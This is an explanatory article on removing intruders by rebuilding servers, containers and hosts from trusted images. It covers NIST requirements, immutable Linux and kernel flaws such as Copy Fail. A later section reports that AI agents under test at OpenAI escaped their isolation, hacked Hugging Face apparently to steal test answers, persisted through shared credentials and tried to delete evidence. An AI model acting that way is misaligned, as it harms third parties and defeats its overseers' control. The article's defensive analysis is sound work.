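# Rebuilding machines from known-good images to remove intruders

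## What does it mean to rebuild a machine from a known-good image, and who asks for it?

Rebuilding a machine from a known-good image means erasing its software and reinstalling it from a stored copy that the owner trusts to be free of tampering. This image contains an operating system, such as Linux or Windows, and the programs and settings the machine needs. Security engineers use the method against intruders who have already broken in. Unlike many defences, it works even if nobody has noticed the intruder. For example, an organisation that rebuilds a server every Sunday night removes a program that an intruder hid on its disk on Wednesday.

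Reimaging means erasing and reinstalling one machine. Refresh is a broader term for any return to a known-good state, including a restart that discards all changes and the replacement of an old server with a new one. The refresh interval is the time between one refresh of a machine and the next.

### One compromised server

Suppose a company's server answers requests from the internet, and an attacker uses a flaw in one of its programs to run a command of his choosing. He could lose this access if the program crashes, the administrator restarts the machine, or the program's supplier releases a fix. So he sets up access that will last. He might add a user account, or change a file so that a program of his starts whenever the machine does. Anything that gives him continued access in this way is a foothold, and his ability to keep that access through restarts, updates and rebuilds is persistence.

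A week later the supplier publishes a patch, and the administrator installs it. The patch fixes the faulty code, so nobody can now enter the way the attacker did. But he doesn't need to enter again, because his account still works and his program still starts with the machine. The patch changed only the faulty program, and his foothold is elsewhere on the disk.

To clean the server by hand, the administrator would have to find every change the intruder made, and the cleanup would fail if he missed one. He would also be searching with the server's own tools, which an intruder with full control can alter to hide his own files.

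Reimaging removes an intruder's changes, such as an added account or an altered startup file, without the administrator having to find them. He takes the server out of service and starts it from the network or a separate disk, so that the software he distrusts is not running while he works. He erases the server's disk and writes the known-good image onto it. Then he applies any patches newer than the image, restores the settings, and brings back whatever data the server needs from a source the intruder could not have touched.

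The server in the example therefore needs both patching and rebuilding. Patching alone leaves the intruder in place, and rebuilding alone, from an image older than the patch, restores the flaw, so the attacker can break in again.

### What an ordinary rebuild leaves alone

Everyday reimaging tools usually leave firmware unchanged. Firmware is software stored in chips on the hardware rather than on the disk, and some of it runs before the operating system does. In a harmless example from 2026, a user on a Microsoft community page had put a fresh copy of Windows 11 on a Dell computer and still got a warning that the machine had not applied its new Secure Boot certificates. (Secure Boot checks at startup that the software about to run carries a signature the machine accepts.) The reply said this was expected because Secure Boot settings are stored in the firmware and persist across reimaging.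 Malicious code in the same chips could survive for the same reason, so it matters whether "reimaging" includes firmware. The standards discussed below have not always treated this the same way.

In a data centre, a rebuild may replace only one of several layers. A host is the physical or virtual machine on which other programs run. A container is a short-lived isolated environment for a program, which starts from its own image but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Deleting a container removes what an intruder did inside it but leaves the host untouched, so an intruder who has already crossed from the container to the host keeps that access. The control plane is the software layer above the hosts that decides what runs where; Kubernetes is a common example. Because the control plane can start any program on any host, an intruder who controls it can regain access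 to a server minutes after the rebuild.

### Why AI developers have reason to care

The most valuable thing many AI developers own is their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Other companies can often keep their valuable files in a few places, but weights have to be in the memory of the machines that train or run the model, and a large training run or a popular service uses a great many machines. To steal the weights, an intruder needs access to only one machine with a complete copy, or to several that each hold a part.

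Regular rebuilds also limit how long an intruder can spend copying weights from one machine. This helps only if the machine is rebuilt before the theft is complete. Weights are large, and a thief who copies them out at full speed risks attracting attention. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to copy. If the developer rebuilds the machine every week, the intruder loses access before finishing and must break in again to continue. This example favours the developer, because an intruder on ten machines could divide the work and finish in little more than a day. A rebuild also cannot recover data already taken.

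### Two older reasons for rebuilding

The practice grew out of two traditions, neither of which began as a defence against spies. One is the daily work of running servers. When administrators repair and adjust machines by hand for years, the machines develop undocumented differences, and a fix that works on one can fail on another. Engineers responded by destroying servers and recreating them from a written description. They call a server that is regularly destroyed and rebuilt a phoenix server. An immutable server follows a stricter rule that nobody changes it after it starts. To update it, operators start a new server from a new image and delete the old one. These habits kept servers consistent and let operators recover quickly from mistakes. They also improved security, because rebuilding a server removes an intruder's changes along with an administrator's undocumented ones.

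The other tradition is research on fault tolerance, the study of systems that keep working while some of their parts fail. Programs that run for a long time can accumulate errors and slowly use up memory, and restarting them early is often less disruptive than waiting for them to fail. Researchers applied this idea to machines that an attacker controls and called it proactive recovery.

Operators who rebuild machines to keep them consistent can wait until there is an update to install, but those who rebuild to remove intruders have to do it even when nothing has changed and nothing seems wrong. That is harder to justify to the people whose service it interrupts.

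### What the NIST standards ask for

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known formal statement of the practice, control SI-14 in its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. SI-14 covers non-persistence, the principle that components start from a known state and that the system ends them after a session or a set time. The reference site STIG Viewer carries what appears to be an older wording of SI-14, which already includes the main argument that the organisation does not first have to find out whether anyone has compromised the component.

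*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, SP 800-172 (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), turned the principle into a requirement that an agency can put in a contract. It covers unclassified information that US law, regulation or government policy requires holders to protect, when that information is on the systems of contractors and other outside organisations. The requirements are meant to counter the advanced persistent threat, NIST's term for a skilled, well-funded group that pursues a target over a long period and adapts to its defences.

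Under Requirement 3.14.4e, an organisation must refresh certain systems and components "from a known, trusted state" at a certain frequency. NIST leaves the systems and the frequency blank, so an organisation that refreshes one server a year could meet the letter of the requirement if its contract set those values.

In the discussion under the requirement, Ross and colleagues write that organisations facing this kind of opponent assume that over time "a percentage of attacks will be successful". From this premise they give two separate reasons for refreshing, one stronger than the other.

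One reason for periodic refreshes is that a component which exists only briefly gives an attacker too little time to exploit its weaknesses. That holds for an attack that needs days of exploration, but much less well for an automated attack on a known flaw, which may need only seconds. The replacement server will also have the same flaw unless somebody has patched the image. The other reason is that the organisation does not need to know whether a compromise has occurred, "something that may often be difficult to determine". This is the better argument because it holds for any foothold the refresh reaches, however fast the attacker works.

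Under the guidance, refreshes should be frequent enough to prevent an attack from spreading or having its intended effect, but not so frequent that the system becomes unstable. The discussion doesn't include a way to convert either limit into hours or days.

For Ross and colleagues, reimaging includes reinstalling firmware, operating systems and applications from a known, trusted source, installing patches, reapplying configuration settings, and refreshing data from such a source. By that definition, the administrator in the earlier example who erased the disk but left the chips alone only partly reimaged the machine. For services, they suggest "infrastructure as code", in which engineers describe their servers in files and a program builds, tests and deploys the servers from those files. A rebuild can then run without anyone's help.

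Refreshing does not replace the other defences in the list. Ross and colleagues separately require continuous monitoring (3.14.2e) and checks on the integrity of important software (3.14.1e). Those checks use signatures or a root of trust, a component whose own correctness is assumed and which checks what starts after it. Refreshing is also in some tension with requirement 3.13.1e, on diversity, which warns that a technique that works against one of a set of identical components will work equally well against the rest. A single image is cheap to maintain and easy to inspect, but every machine built from it has the same weaknesses. Ross and colleagues recommend variety in selected critical components and do not expect organisations to keep several versions of everything.

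### The 2026 revision and the question of firmware

NIST released a new edition, Revision 3, on 13 May 2026. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports 80 new requirements, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed. The public draft of September 2025, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), divided the content of 3.14.4e among three requirements, each taken from a part of SI-14.

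| Draft requirement | What the organisation must do | Source in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| 03.14.04E, Refresh From Trusted Sources | Take the software and data for a refresh from sources it has named as trusted | SI-14(1) |
| 03.14.05E, Non-Persistent Information | Refresh chosen information at a set frequency or generate it on demand, and delete it when no longer needed | SI-14(2) |
| 03.14.15E, Non-Persistent System Components and Services | Start chosen components from a known state, and end them after each session or at a set frequency | SI-14 |

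The draft makes it clearer than before that a refresh depends on the copy it starts from, because it gives that copy a separate requirement. Its examples of trusted sources are write-once media and offline secure storage. An intruder who can alter a company's stored images can survive the rebuild.

The draft is less clear about firmware. The 2021 sentence that counted firmware as part of reimaging does not appear under any of the three requirements. The discussion of 03.14.15E still recommends "periodically reimaging components", but doesn't specify what that includes. An organisation working from the draft alone could erase and rewrite its disks, leave the firmware untouched, and reasonably believe that it had complied. Under a separate entry, 03.14.10E, organisations protect boot firmware by checking updates before applying them and by stopping unauthorised processes from changing it. Ross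 and Pillitteri warn in the same entry that code hidden in firmware can give malicious software a lasting presence. These measures are meant to keep intruders out of the firmware, but they don't remove one who is already there, which was the point of reinstalling firmware in the 2021 text. The final edition, not the draft, is what counts in a contract, so anyone who relies on this point should check the final wording.

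The lists of effects that each requirement should have on an attacker also differ. The list for 3.14.4e included "expunge", the word that best fits removing something already inside. The draft's lists for the three successors include words such as "preempt" and "shorten", but not "expunge". This omission does not support much of a conclusion, because the discussion of 03.14.15E keeps the argument that an organisation need not know of a compromise beforehand, and strengthens it by describing finding out as potentially "difficult or impossible".

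### Who has to comply

Few organisations have a general duty to do this. Pillitteri and Ross (2026) state in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, the final Revision 3, that the requirements apply only when a federal agency selects and requires them, and that agencies are not expected to select them all. According to the draft, none of the three refresh requirements strengthens a specific item in SP 800-171, the basic list that SP 800-172 supplements. NIST thus treats regular refreshing as an extra measure for critical programmes and high-value assets.

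The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) uses to check its contractors, is the largest test of which requirements an agency will select. According to the Wiley alert, a contractor at Level 3, the highest tier, must already hold Level 2, carry out 24 requirements from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172, and pass a government assessment. Requirement 3.14.4e appears not to be among the 24; the definitive list is the table at § 170.14(c)(4) of the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. If the omission is confirmed, a company can reach the top tier without rebuilding any machine on a schedule. The department would have to make a new rule before the certification could use Revision 3, so the revision will not change this by itself.

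Weights that a private AI developer trains for its own products do not count as the government-protected information covered by SP 800-172 just because they are valuable. The developer would have to meet the requirements if a contract, grant or other agreement with a federal agency included them. Otherwise it may adopt them voluntarily, as NIST allows any organisation to do. It would then have to decide which machines to rebuild and how often, because the 2021 requirement leaves both blank.

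## How does replacing a server or container remove an intruder?

A rebuild removes an intruder only if it replaces the part of the system where the intruder has a foothold. An organisation therefore has to decide which parts of the system each rebuild replaces, as well as how often to rebuild.

### Where a foothold can sit

The easiest foothold to remove is code that exists only in memory. An intruder can run a program without saving it to disk, or insert code into a program that is already running. In both cases, the code disappears when the process, meaning that running copy of the program, ends.

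An intruder in a container can also change its files. A container image consists of read-only layers, for example a basic Linux system with the application above it. When a container starts, the container software adds an empty writable layer on top. Any file that a program in the container creates or changes goes into this layer, and the image stays as it was.

An intruder can also use the host's own file system to keep his access. He can add a service that runs whenever the machine starts, or a job that runs at set times. He can create an account, or add his own login key to an existing one, and come back later as if he were an administrator.

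Linux can also load extra pieces of kernel code, called modules, while running. A malicious module can hide an intruder's files and processes from every other program on the machine. The loaded module is in memory, so the intruder needs something on the disk to load it again after a restart. The boot partition, a separate part of the disk, usually holds the kernel file and the small program that starts it. Code there runs before the rest of the operating system. Firmware is not stored on the disk.

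| Place of the foothold | Restart a process | Replace a container | Reimage the host | Reimage the host and rewrite firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Removes it from that process | Removes it from that container's processes | Removes | Removes |
| Container's writable layer | Leaves | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Host's file system | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Removes |
| Kernel | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Removes |
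| Boot partition | Leaves | Leaves | Removes, if the image includes this partition | Removes, if the image includes this partition |
| Firmware | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Removes it from the chips that the operator rewrites |

The table applies when the intruder has a single foothold and reimaging erases every disk. An intruder with several footholds can use the deepest one to restore the others. For example, if a startup service he installed on the host puts his program back into each new container, replacing the container every hour achieves little. Many rebuilds also keep a data volume because the server needs its files afterwards, and a foothold on that volume survives.

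A plain reboot clears all memory, including the kernel's, but doesn't change the disks. On an ordinary server, any startup service the intruder installed then runs again. A reboot is much more effective at removing an intruder from a server where almost nothing on the disk can change.

### How an immutable server works

*Immutable Infrastructure*, a glossary entry from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes two ways to keep machines unchanged. An automated process can overwrite unauthorised changes, or the system can prevent changes. Several versions of Linux made for running containers prevent them, including Talos Linux from Sidero Labs, Amazon's Bottlerocket, and Flatcar. AI developers can use these systems too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports Bottlerocket on machines with GPUs, the processors that do most AI training.

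Engineers first assemble the kernel, the system programs and their default settings into one image and sign it. A machine can use the signature to check who produced the image and whether anyone has changed it since signing, but not whether an intruder tampered with it beforehand. These images are small, so an intruder has fewer programs to attack or misuse. InfoQ (2025) counts 12 executable programs in Talos and more than 250 in Bottlerocket, while Sidero Labs says Talos has fewer than 50.

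**Checking the disk.** The server starts with its system partition read-only. On Bottlerocket and Flatcar, the Linux kernel's dm-verity feature also checks the partition's contents. When engineers build the image, they divide the partition into blocks, often of 4,096 bytes, and compute a hash of each one, which is a short number that changes if anything in the block changes. With the widely used SHA-256 method, each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in a 4,096-byte block. The engineers then hash these blocks of hashes, and repeat this until one hash is left, called the root hash.

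The Linux kernel's *dm-verity* documentation uses the example of a 128-mebibyte partition of 32,768 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 256 blocks, the hashes of those 256 fill two, and the hashes of those two fit in one. The tree adds 259 blocks, less than 1% of the partition's size, and a single 32-byte root hash covers all the data and hashes beneath it.

When a program reads a block from the disk, the kernel computes the block's hash and compares it with the hash stored in the tree. It then checks that part of the tree against the level above, and so on up to the root hash. If any comparison fails, the read fails, and an administrator can set the machine to restart or halt when this happens. An intruder might get around the read-only setting by writing straight to the disk underneath the file system, but the kernel would reject the altered block the next time it was read from the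 disk.

An intruder could defeat the check by replacing the root hash along with the data, because nothing in the tree protects the root hash. It therefore has to come from a trustworthy source. The kernel can require a valid signature on it, or an earlier stage of the startup process can supply it after passing its own checks. Bottlerocket's *Restricted Filesystem* page describes the comparison as happening after every write, but the kernel documentation describes it as happening when data is read, which makes more sense for a read-only partition.

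Talos protects its system differently, by running it from a read-only copy in memory. The whole system takes up less than 80 MB.

**Keeping the writable parts separate.** No server can be entirely read-only, since it has to store logs, settings and container images. Bottlerocket keeps its `/etc` directory, where Linux systems hold most of their settings, in temporary storage that a reboot clears. Other writable files survive a reboot. SELinux, a Linux feature, uses a label on each of these files to restrict which programs can change it, but the Bottlerocket project acknowledges that a user with enough privileges can alter the labels. *Some notes about Bottlerocket security* describes a second volume that holds container images.

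Talos recreates its `/system` directory at every start. But according to Sidero Labs' *Architecture*, which describes an older release than the current 1.13, the contents of `/var` survive both reboots and upgrades, and by default only a reset wipes them. The software that stores and starts containers keeps its files in `/var`. If an intruder altered a container image stored there, the change could come back every time the host used that image. Talos labels the partition that holds `/var` "EPHEMERAL", and Sidero Labs advertises that nothing persists between reboots, but the technical description is a better guide for anyone planning to remove intruders by rebooting.

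**Removing remote login.** Administrators normally manage Linux servers through SSH, a program for logging in from another machine and typing commands. Talos has no SSH and no shell, the program that would run those commands. Administrators instead send requests to a management interface, and both sides prove their identity with certificates. An intruder therefore can't keep access by adding an SSH key, although a stolen administrator's certificate would still be useful to him. Bottlerocket's image also lacks an SSH server and a shell, but AWS turns on a control container by default that lets administrators open shell sessions. Flatcar keeps SSH and lets administrators load kernel modules while it runs. Bottlerocket's kernel lockdown setting can block modules that lack a valid signature.

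In July 2026, Talos users had to install a complete new image, rather than a patch, to fix Januscape, a flaw in the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) directed them to version 1.13.6, which contained a repaired kernel. A commonly suggested temporary fix was to turn off the vulnerable feature with a startup setting, but on typical physical servers Talos silently ignored that setting, so an administrator might not have noticed that the fix had failed. A system that resists an intruder's changes can also resist an administrator's emergency fix.

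An upgrade like this also replaces less than a full reimage does. Upgrading Talos every month installs a new operating system each time but leaves any foothold in `/var`. To remove that too, the operator has to reset the machine, or delete the server and its volumes and start a new one.

### What deleting a container destroys

Deleting a container ends its processes and discards its writable layer, and the replacement starts with an empty one. Stopping and restarting a container may not be enough, because Docker, a common container tool, keeps the writable layer until somebody deletes the container. Deleting a container does not remove any volume that it shared with the host or reached over the network.

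The bigger limit is that containers share the host's kernel. An intruder can exploit a flaw in the kernel to reach the host, and deleting the container then won't remove them.

A flaw known as Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) made this a practical concern in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* reports that the security firm Theori disclosed it on 29 April and that the same attack worked on most major versions of Linux. Within days, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working attack was already circulating and that cloud and Kubernetes systems were at risk.

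Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid reading them from disk again. The Copy Fail flaw let an ordinary user change the cached copy of a file that he had no right to alter. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* notice explains that containers did not confine the damage because all processes on a host share one page cache, whichever container they belong to.

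Suppose two containers on a host share an image layer, and an intruder controls one of them. He changes the cached copy of a program in that layer, and the other container then runs his version. If that container has special access to the host, he can take over the host. Replacing the containers might not remove the altered program. The image on disk is still clean, but a new container can read the altered copy from the cache for as long as the kernel keeps it there.

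The attack also worked on Talos, despite its read-only system. According to GitLab's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, someone who could start a container on a worker machine could gain full control of that machine and read its secrets, even without elevated Kubernetes permissions. The entry rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and lists every Talos version before 1.12.7 as affected.

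Sidero Labs' *Exploit Fail* argues that the practical effect on Talos was small because the published attack script needed Python and a particular kind of program that always runs with administrator rights, and a Talos host has neither. That would stop the original script but not the version written for Kubernetes, because containers bring their own programs. Sidero Labs concedes that the attack could go through any container with host-level access, including device plugins, the programs that give other containers access to hardware such as GPUs. Its better argument is that Talos versions with a repaired kernel were already out when the flaw became public, so operators who had kept up with routine upgrades were already protected.

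### Throwaway virtual machines

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Operators can start one from an image for a single job and delete it afterwards, as they would an ephemeral container. An intruder who uses Copy Fail inside a virtual machine gains control of that machine's kernel and page cache, but deleting the machine destroys both. To reach the physical host, the intruder also needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start than containers because each one has to load its own operating system.

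Januscape was a flaw of this kind. The University of Michigan's notice *Januscape Linux flaw* describes it as 16 years old and lists two conditions for an attack. The attacker needs full administrator rights inside the virtual machine, which public cloud customers normally have on the machines they rent. The host must also allow nested virtualization, which is running virtual machines inside other virtual machines. A successful attacker can control the host and every other virtual machine on it, so deleting the virtual machine where the attack began would not remove the attacker.

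The public evidence that Januscape allowed a full takeover was weaker than the evidence for Copy Fail. According to Ubuntu, the published demonstration only crashed the host, although some reports claimed that a complete attack existed. Virtual machines still seem better than containers for running untrusted code, because an intruder who compromises a virtual machine's kernel must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. But the host also needs to be refreshed in either case, and replacing virtual machines doesn't fix Januscape, because the fix has to go into the host's kernel.

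### Blocking a foothold and removing one

Replacing a server or container removes a foothold that is already there. This is a separate benefit from running a read-only system, which makes a foothold harder to write. Operators of immutable servers usually aim for both, but an organisation can have either without the other.

If an operator reimages an ordinary server every night, an intruder can still install a startup service during the day, but the next reimaging removes it. On an immutable server, the read-only system prevents him from installing one. However, a startup service would only help him when the machine restarts, so if the server runs for a year without restarting, his program can stay in memory the whole time.

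Checking the disk doesn't solve this. The kernel applies dm-verity's check as it reads a block from the disk into the page cache, and Copy Fail changes the cached copy afterwards. SUSE, which makes another version of Linux, warned that tools that compare files with their expected checksums would find nothing wrong, because the file on the disk had not changed. SUSE also noted that a reboot makes the traces disappear. This helps remove the intruder but makes it harder to find out what he did, so investigators who suspect a break-in may want to copy the machine's memory before anyone restarts it.

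If an intruder can write to very little of the disk, a reboot does much of what reimaging does on an ordinary server, and usually takes less time. Diskless machines load their system over the network at each start, so an intruder has no local disk to hide on, but could still persist in the firmware. The 2025 draft from NIST includes diskless machines under a separate requirement, 03.13.11E, for components with minimal functions and storage.

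Even a reboot can be disruptive when a machine is in the middle of a long job. On the morning of 30 April 2026, the staff of a university computing cluster found that it was vulnerable to Copy Fail and restarted it quickly rather than leave it exposed. The restart killed every running job, according to Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026).

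## How do intruders get back in after a rebuild?

Suppose the administrator from the earlier example has reimaged and patched his server, so the intruder's account and startup program are gone. If the intruder copied an administrator's password before the rebuild, he can still log in, because the rebuild didn't change the password. This works even if the image was clean and nothing survived in the firmware. Intruders have several other ways back in that don't require altered firmware or a tampered image.

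### Through the same hole

If nobody patches the server, the intruder can repeat his original attack after each rebuild, so even a server rebuilt every night could have an intruder on it for most of the day. Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2019) call this "a loop of infections and recoveries" in *Survivor*. An administrator can't always break the loop at once, because he may not know which flaw the intruder used, or the supplier may not have released a patch yet.

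Survivor is a Linux prototype for this waiting period. It restores a compromised service, such as a web server, and takes away some of its privileges so that an intruder who gets in again can do less. While the service runs normally, Survivor saves the service's state and files at intervals and records which files the service changes. When an intrusion detector raises an alarm, Survivor returns the service and its changed files to the last saved state before the first related alarm, then applies the new restrictions before the service starts again.

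For example, Survivor could give a web server read-only access to the disk. The server could still send out pages but could no longer record who visited. An intruder could not write a foothold to the disk or encrypt the files. Administrators rate in advance how much harm would come from losing each privilege and from each kind of malicious behaviour. Survivor uses these ratings to choose a restriction, and the administrators lift it once they have a patch.

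In tests by Chevalier and colleagues, the prototype removed the effects of the intrusions, and services survived reinfection. The slowdown was usually small, but it was larger for services that write many small files in bursts. Survivor's main weakness is that it needs an alarm, while a scheduled rebuild works without one. It also treats everything saved before the first alarm as clean, which would be wrong if the intruder had been there undetected for months. Operators can apply the basic idea without the detector by giving a server fewer privileges after any rebuild.

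### With credentials that still work

Intruders can get back in with stolen credentials, such as passwords or login keys, which a person or program uses to prove its identity to another machine. Rebuilding one machine doesn't change which credentials the others accept. An automated rebuild may even restore stolen credentials, because the new server needs passwords for its database and storage, and the rebuild often copies in the old ones.

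Short-lived credentials reduce this problem. Many systems issue tokens, which are digital passes that expire after minutes or hours, so a thief who copies one soon has to steal another. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials and giving each account as few permissions as possible. But machines accept a token because it carries a valid signature, so an intruder who steals the signing key can make as many new tokens as he likes. The operator has to replace the key to stop him, because revoking the old tokens doesn't prevent him from making new ones.

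On 19 July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI made themselves administrators again with a signing key they found in the storage of an internal package server, where earlier agents had left it. As OpenAI notes in its technical report on the incident, they did not need to keep a program of their own on the server, because they could make a new administrator token whenever they wanted.

### Through the control plane and kept storage

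Kubernetes stores descriptions of the programs that should be running and starts any that are missing. One kind of description, a DaemonSet, makes it run a copy of a program on every host, including hosts that join later. Operators use DaemonSets for ordinary jobs such as collecting logs, but an intruder with administrator rights over Kubernetes can add one for his own program. Kubernetes will then start that program on each rebuilt host soon after the host joins. Reimaging the hosts doesn't remove the DaemonSet, because Kubernetes keeps it in a separate database.

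Operators can limit this with admission control, a check that Kubernetes makes before it accepts a request to create or change something. For example, the check can block a container that asks for access to its host's files. It does not stop containers that are already running, so operators still have to find and delete those.

An intruder can also get back in through storage that the operator reattaches after the rebuild. Research clusters often give each user a home directory on a shared disk, which appears on every machine the user logs in to. The directory usually holds a list of the login keys that the user's account accepts and a file of commands that run at each login. If an intruder has changed either file, the change also takes effect on the rebuilt machines. Saved training checkpoints can also carry code. Operators can block programs stored on a volume from running, but a program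 stored elsewhere can still read commands from a text file on that volume. It is safer to recreate the settings from a trusted source and reattach only the data.

### From machines that nobody rebuilds

Many organisations have machines that no rebuild schedule covers. Common examples are appliances such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which come from the manufacturer with their own operating system.

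*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a spying campaign that relied on such machines. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had been investigating BRICKSTORM intrusions at US law firms, software providers and other companies since March 2025. Google attributes the intrusions to a group it calls UNC5221 and to related groups, all with suspected links to China.

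The intruders' dwell time, the time between entry and detection or removal, averaged 393 days. The average covers only discovered intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so it is a poor guide to intrusions in general. A victim that rebuilt its ordinary servers every week would have done so 56 times in 393 days without removing an intruder from its firewall.

Security teams often don't monitor appliances or have a full list of them, and the usual detection software doesn't run on them. The intruders used valid credentials to move from the appliances to VMware vCenter, which manages a company's virtual machines. In at least two cases, they used vCenter to copy virtual machines that held important credentials. They took files from the copies without switching them on, so the security software inside never ran. If the company had rebuilt the original virtual machines, the intruders could have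 copied the new ones in the same way.

The intruders also prepared for discovery, typically working through one compromised appliance while keeping two or more others in reserve. In one case, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM on a vCenter server after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to send no traffic until a date months later. A company that checked its network for suspicious traffic after the cleanup would not have detected that copy before then.

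Yoder and colleagues recommend starting with an inventory of appliances, including old ones that should have been retired. Rebuilding requires the same inventory, because nobody can schedule a rebuild for a device that isn't listed.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The models chose and ran commands themselves, in an environment that OpenAI intended to keep separate from the internet. They got out through a flaw in the package server, days after OpenAI had closed an earlier route through the same software. Hugging Face believes the agents attacked it to steal the answers to the test, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

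Agents began their break-in at Hugging Face with a malicious dataset, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When a worker, one of the programs that process datasets on the site, handled the file, it ran the agents' commands. By OpenAI's count, the agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers. The workers ran in containers, so at this stage Hugging Face could have removed the agents by replacing the containers, but another malicious dataset would have let them back in.

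The agents soon moved from a worker to its host, where they collected credentials for the cluster, the group of hosts that one control plane manages. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report by the consultancy noze, says that a configuration mistake gave one shared credential administrator rights on several clusters, and that the agents had set up programs on eleven hosts to restart themselves. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one worker to having high-level access in several clusters. Even a nightly rebuild of the hosts could have come too late, because by then the agents had the credentials to return.

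The agents also used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network. Rebuilding every server Hugging Face owned would not have disconnected that machine.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July.

The agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes, or isolated environments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the attack, counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. They exchanged stolen credentials and working methods through the package server, so when one agent's sandbox ended, another could carry on. They sent commands to the compromised workers through ordinary public websites and often switched sites. They also left programs on Hugging Face's hosts, but losing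 any one of these programs barely hindered the agents as long as the credentials and methods still worked.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face reports that it closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds and "rebuilt the compromised nodes", meaning the hosts in its clusters. It doesn't say how many nodes it rebuilt or what share of its systems they made up. noze gives a figure of eleven hosts, which is probably a minimum. Hugging Face also replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened admission control.

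Replacing the credentials still mattered well after the attack. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported that the agents had stored stolen Hugging Face keys in public web links, which had stayed online for more than two months. Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked the keys in July. If it had only rebuilt its hosts, anyone who found the links could have used the keys.

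### Does rebuilding destroy the evidence?

A common objection to routine rebuilding is that it erases the traces of how an intruder got in. Investigators need those traces to find the hole he used and the credentials he took, so erasing them makes it easier for him to return. The problem is worse with scheduled rebuilds, which can erase the traces of an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

To preserve evidence, operators can copy the machine's disk and memory before rebuilding it, and send its logs to a separate system as the machine produces them. An intruder who controls the machine can then delete only the local copies of the logs. Such deletion was a concern in the Hugging Face case, because Swarm traces found that the agents had tried to remove evidence of their work.

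Preserved records also helped the two companies discover that they were investigating the same attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigators, meanwhile, had reconstructed the attack from logs on their platform and in a sandbox the agents had used. Few victims will also get records from the attacker's side.

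Investigators also used the logs to help determine which credentials to replace. The agents had encoded much of what they stole, and noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest by reversing the encoding, which they could not have done if the logs had been lost with the hosts.

Copying all disks and memory before every scheduled rebuild would be expensive, and the copies would be dangerous to keep. A copy of the memory of a server that runs an AI model can include the model's weights, so the operator would have to guard it as closely as the server. For routine rebuilds, the operator can more realistically rely on logs kept elsewhere and copy disks and memory only when something looks wrong. This approach will sometimes lose traces that existed only in memory.

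Leaving machines alone doesn't preserve the evidence either. Yoder and colleagues often couldn't establish how the BRICKSTORM intruders had first got in, because the break-ins had begun before the victims' oldest surviving logs. In several cases the intruders had deleted the BRICKSTORM backdoor from the live systems, and investigators found it only in backups. Restoring a system from one of those backups could have brought the backdoor back. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rush a rebuild during a known break-in, but a weaker reason not to rebuild on a schedule.

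### The order of an eviction

Once defenders have copied the evidence and worked out which machines the intruder reached, they should close the hole he came through before putting any rebuilt machine online. Otherwise he can attack each one as soon as it connects. If no patch exists, they can switch off or restrict the vulnerable function, as Survivor does.

The defenders next revoke credentials, including any signing keys the intruder could have read. An intruder who is still on a machine can steal the replacements as soon as they arrive there, so the defenders should cancel the old credentials first and give new ones only to machines they have already rebuilt. Some services will stop working between these two steps.

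The control plane has to be clean before the hosts rejoin it. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created. But cleaning a control plane by hand has the same weakness as cleaning a server by hand, since one missed account is enough to let an intruder back in. OpenAI also reimaged the hosts it knew the agents had compromised and started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, including its Kubernetes environment, database and storage.

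The defenders should then rebuild all the affected machines together, including any appliances and virtualisation managers the intruder reached. Routine rebuilds usually go a few machines at a time to keep a service running, but during an eviction this would give the intruder time to move from machines not yet rebuilt to those already clean. The BRICKSTORM intruders had two or more appliances in reserve and could have got back in through any one that the defenders had left for later.

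## How often should machines be rebuilt?

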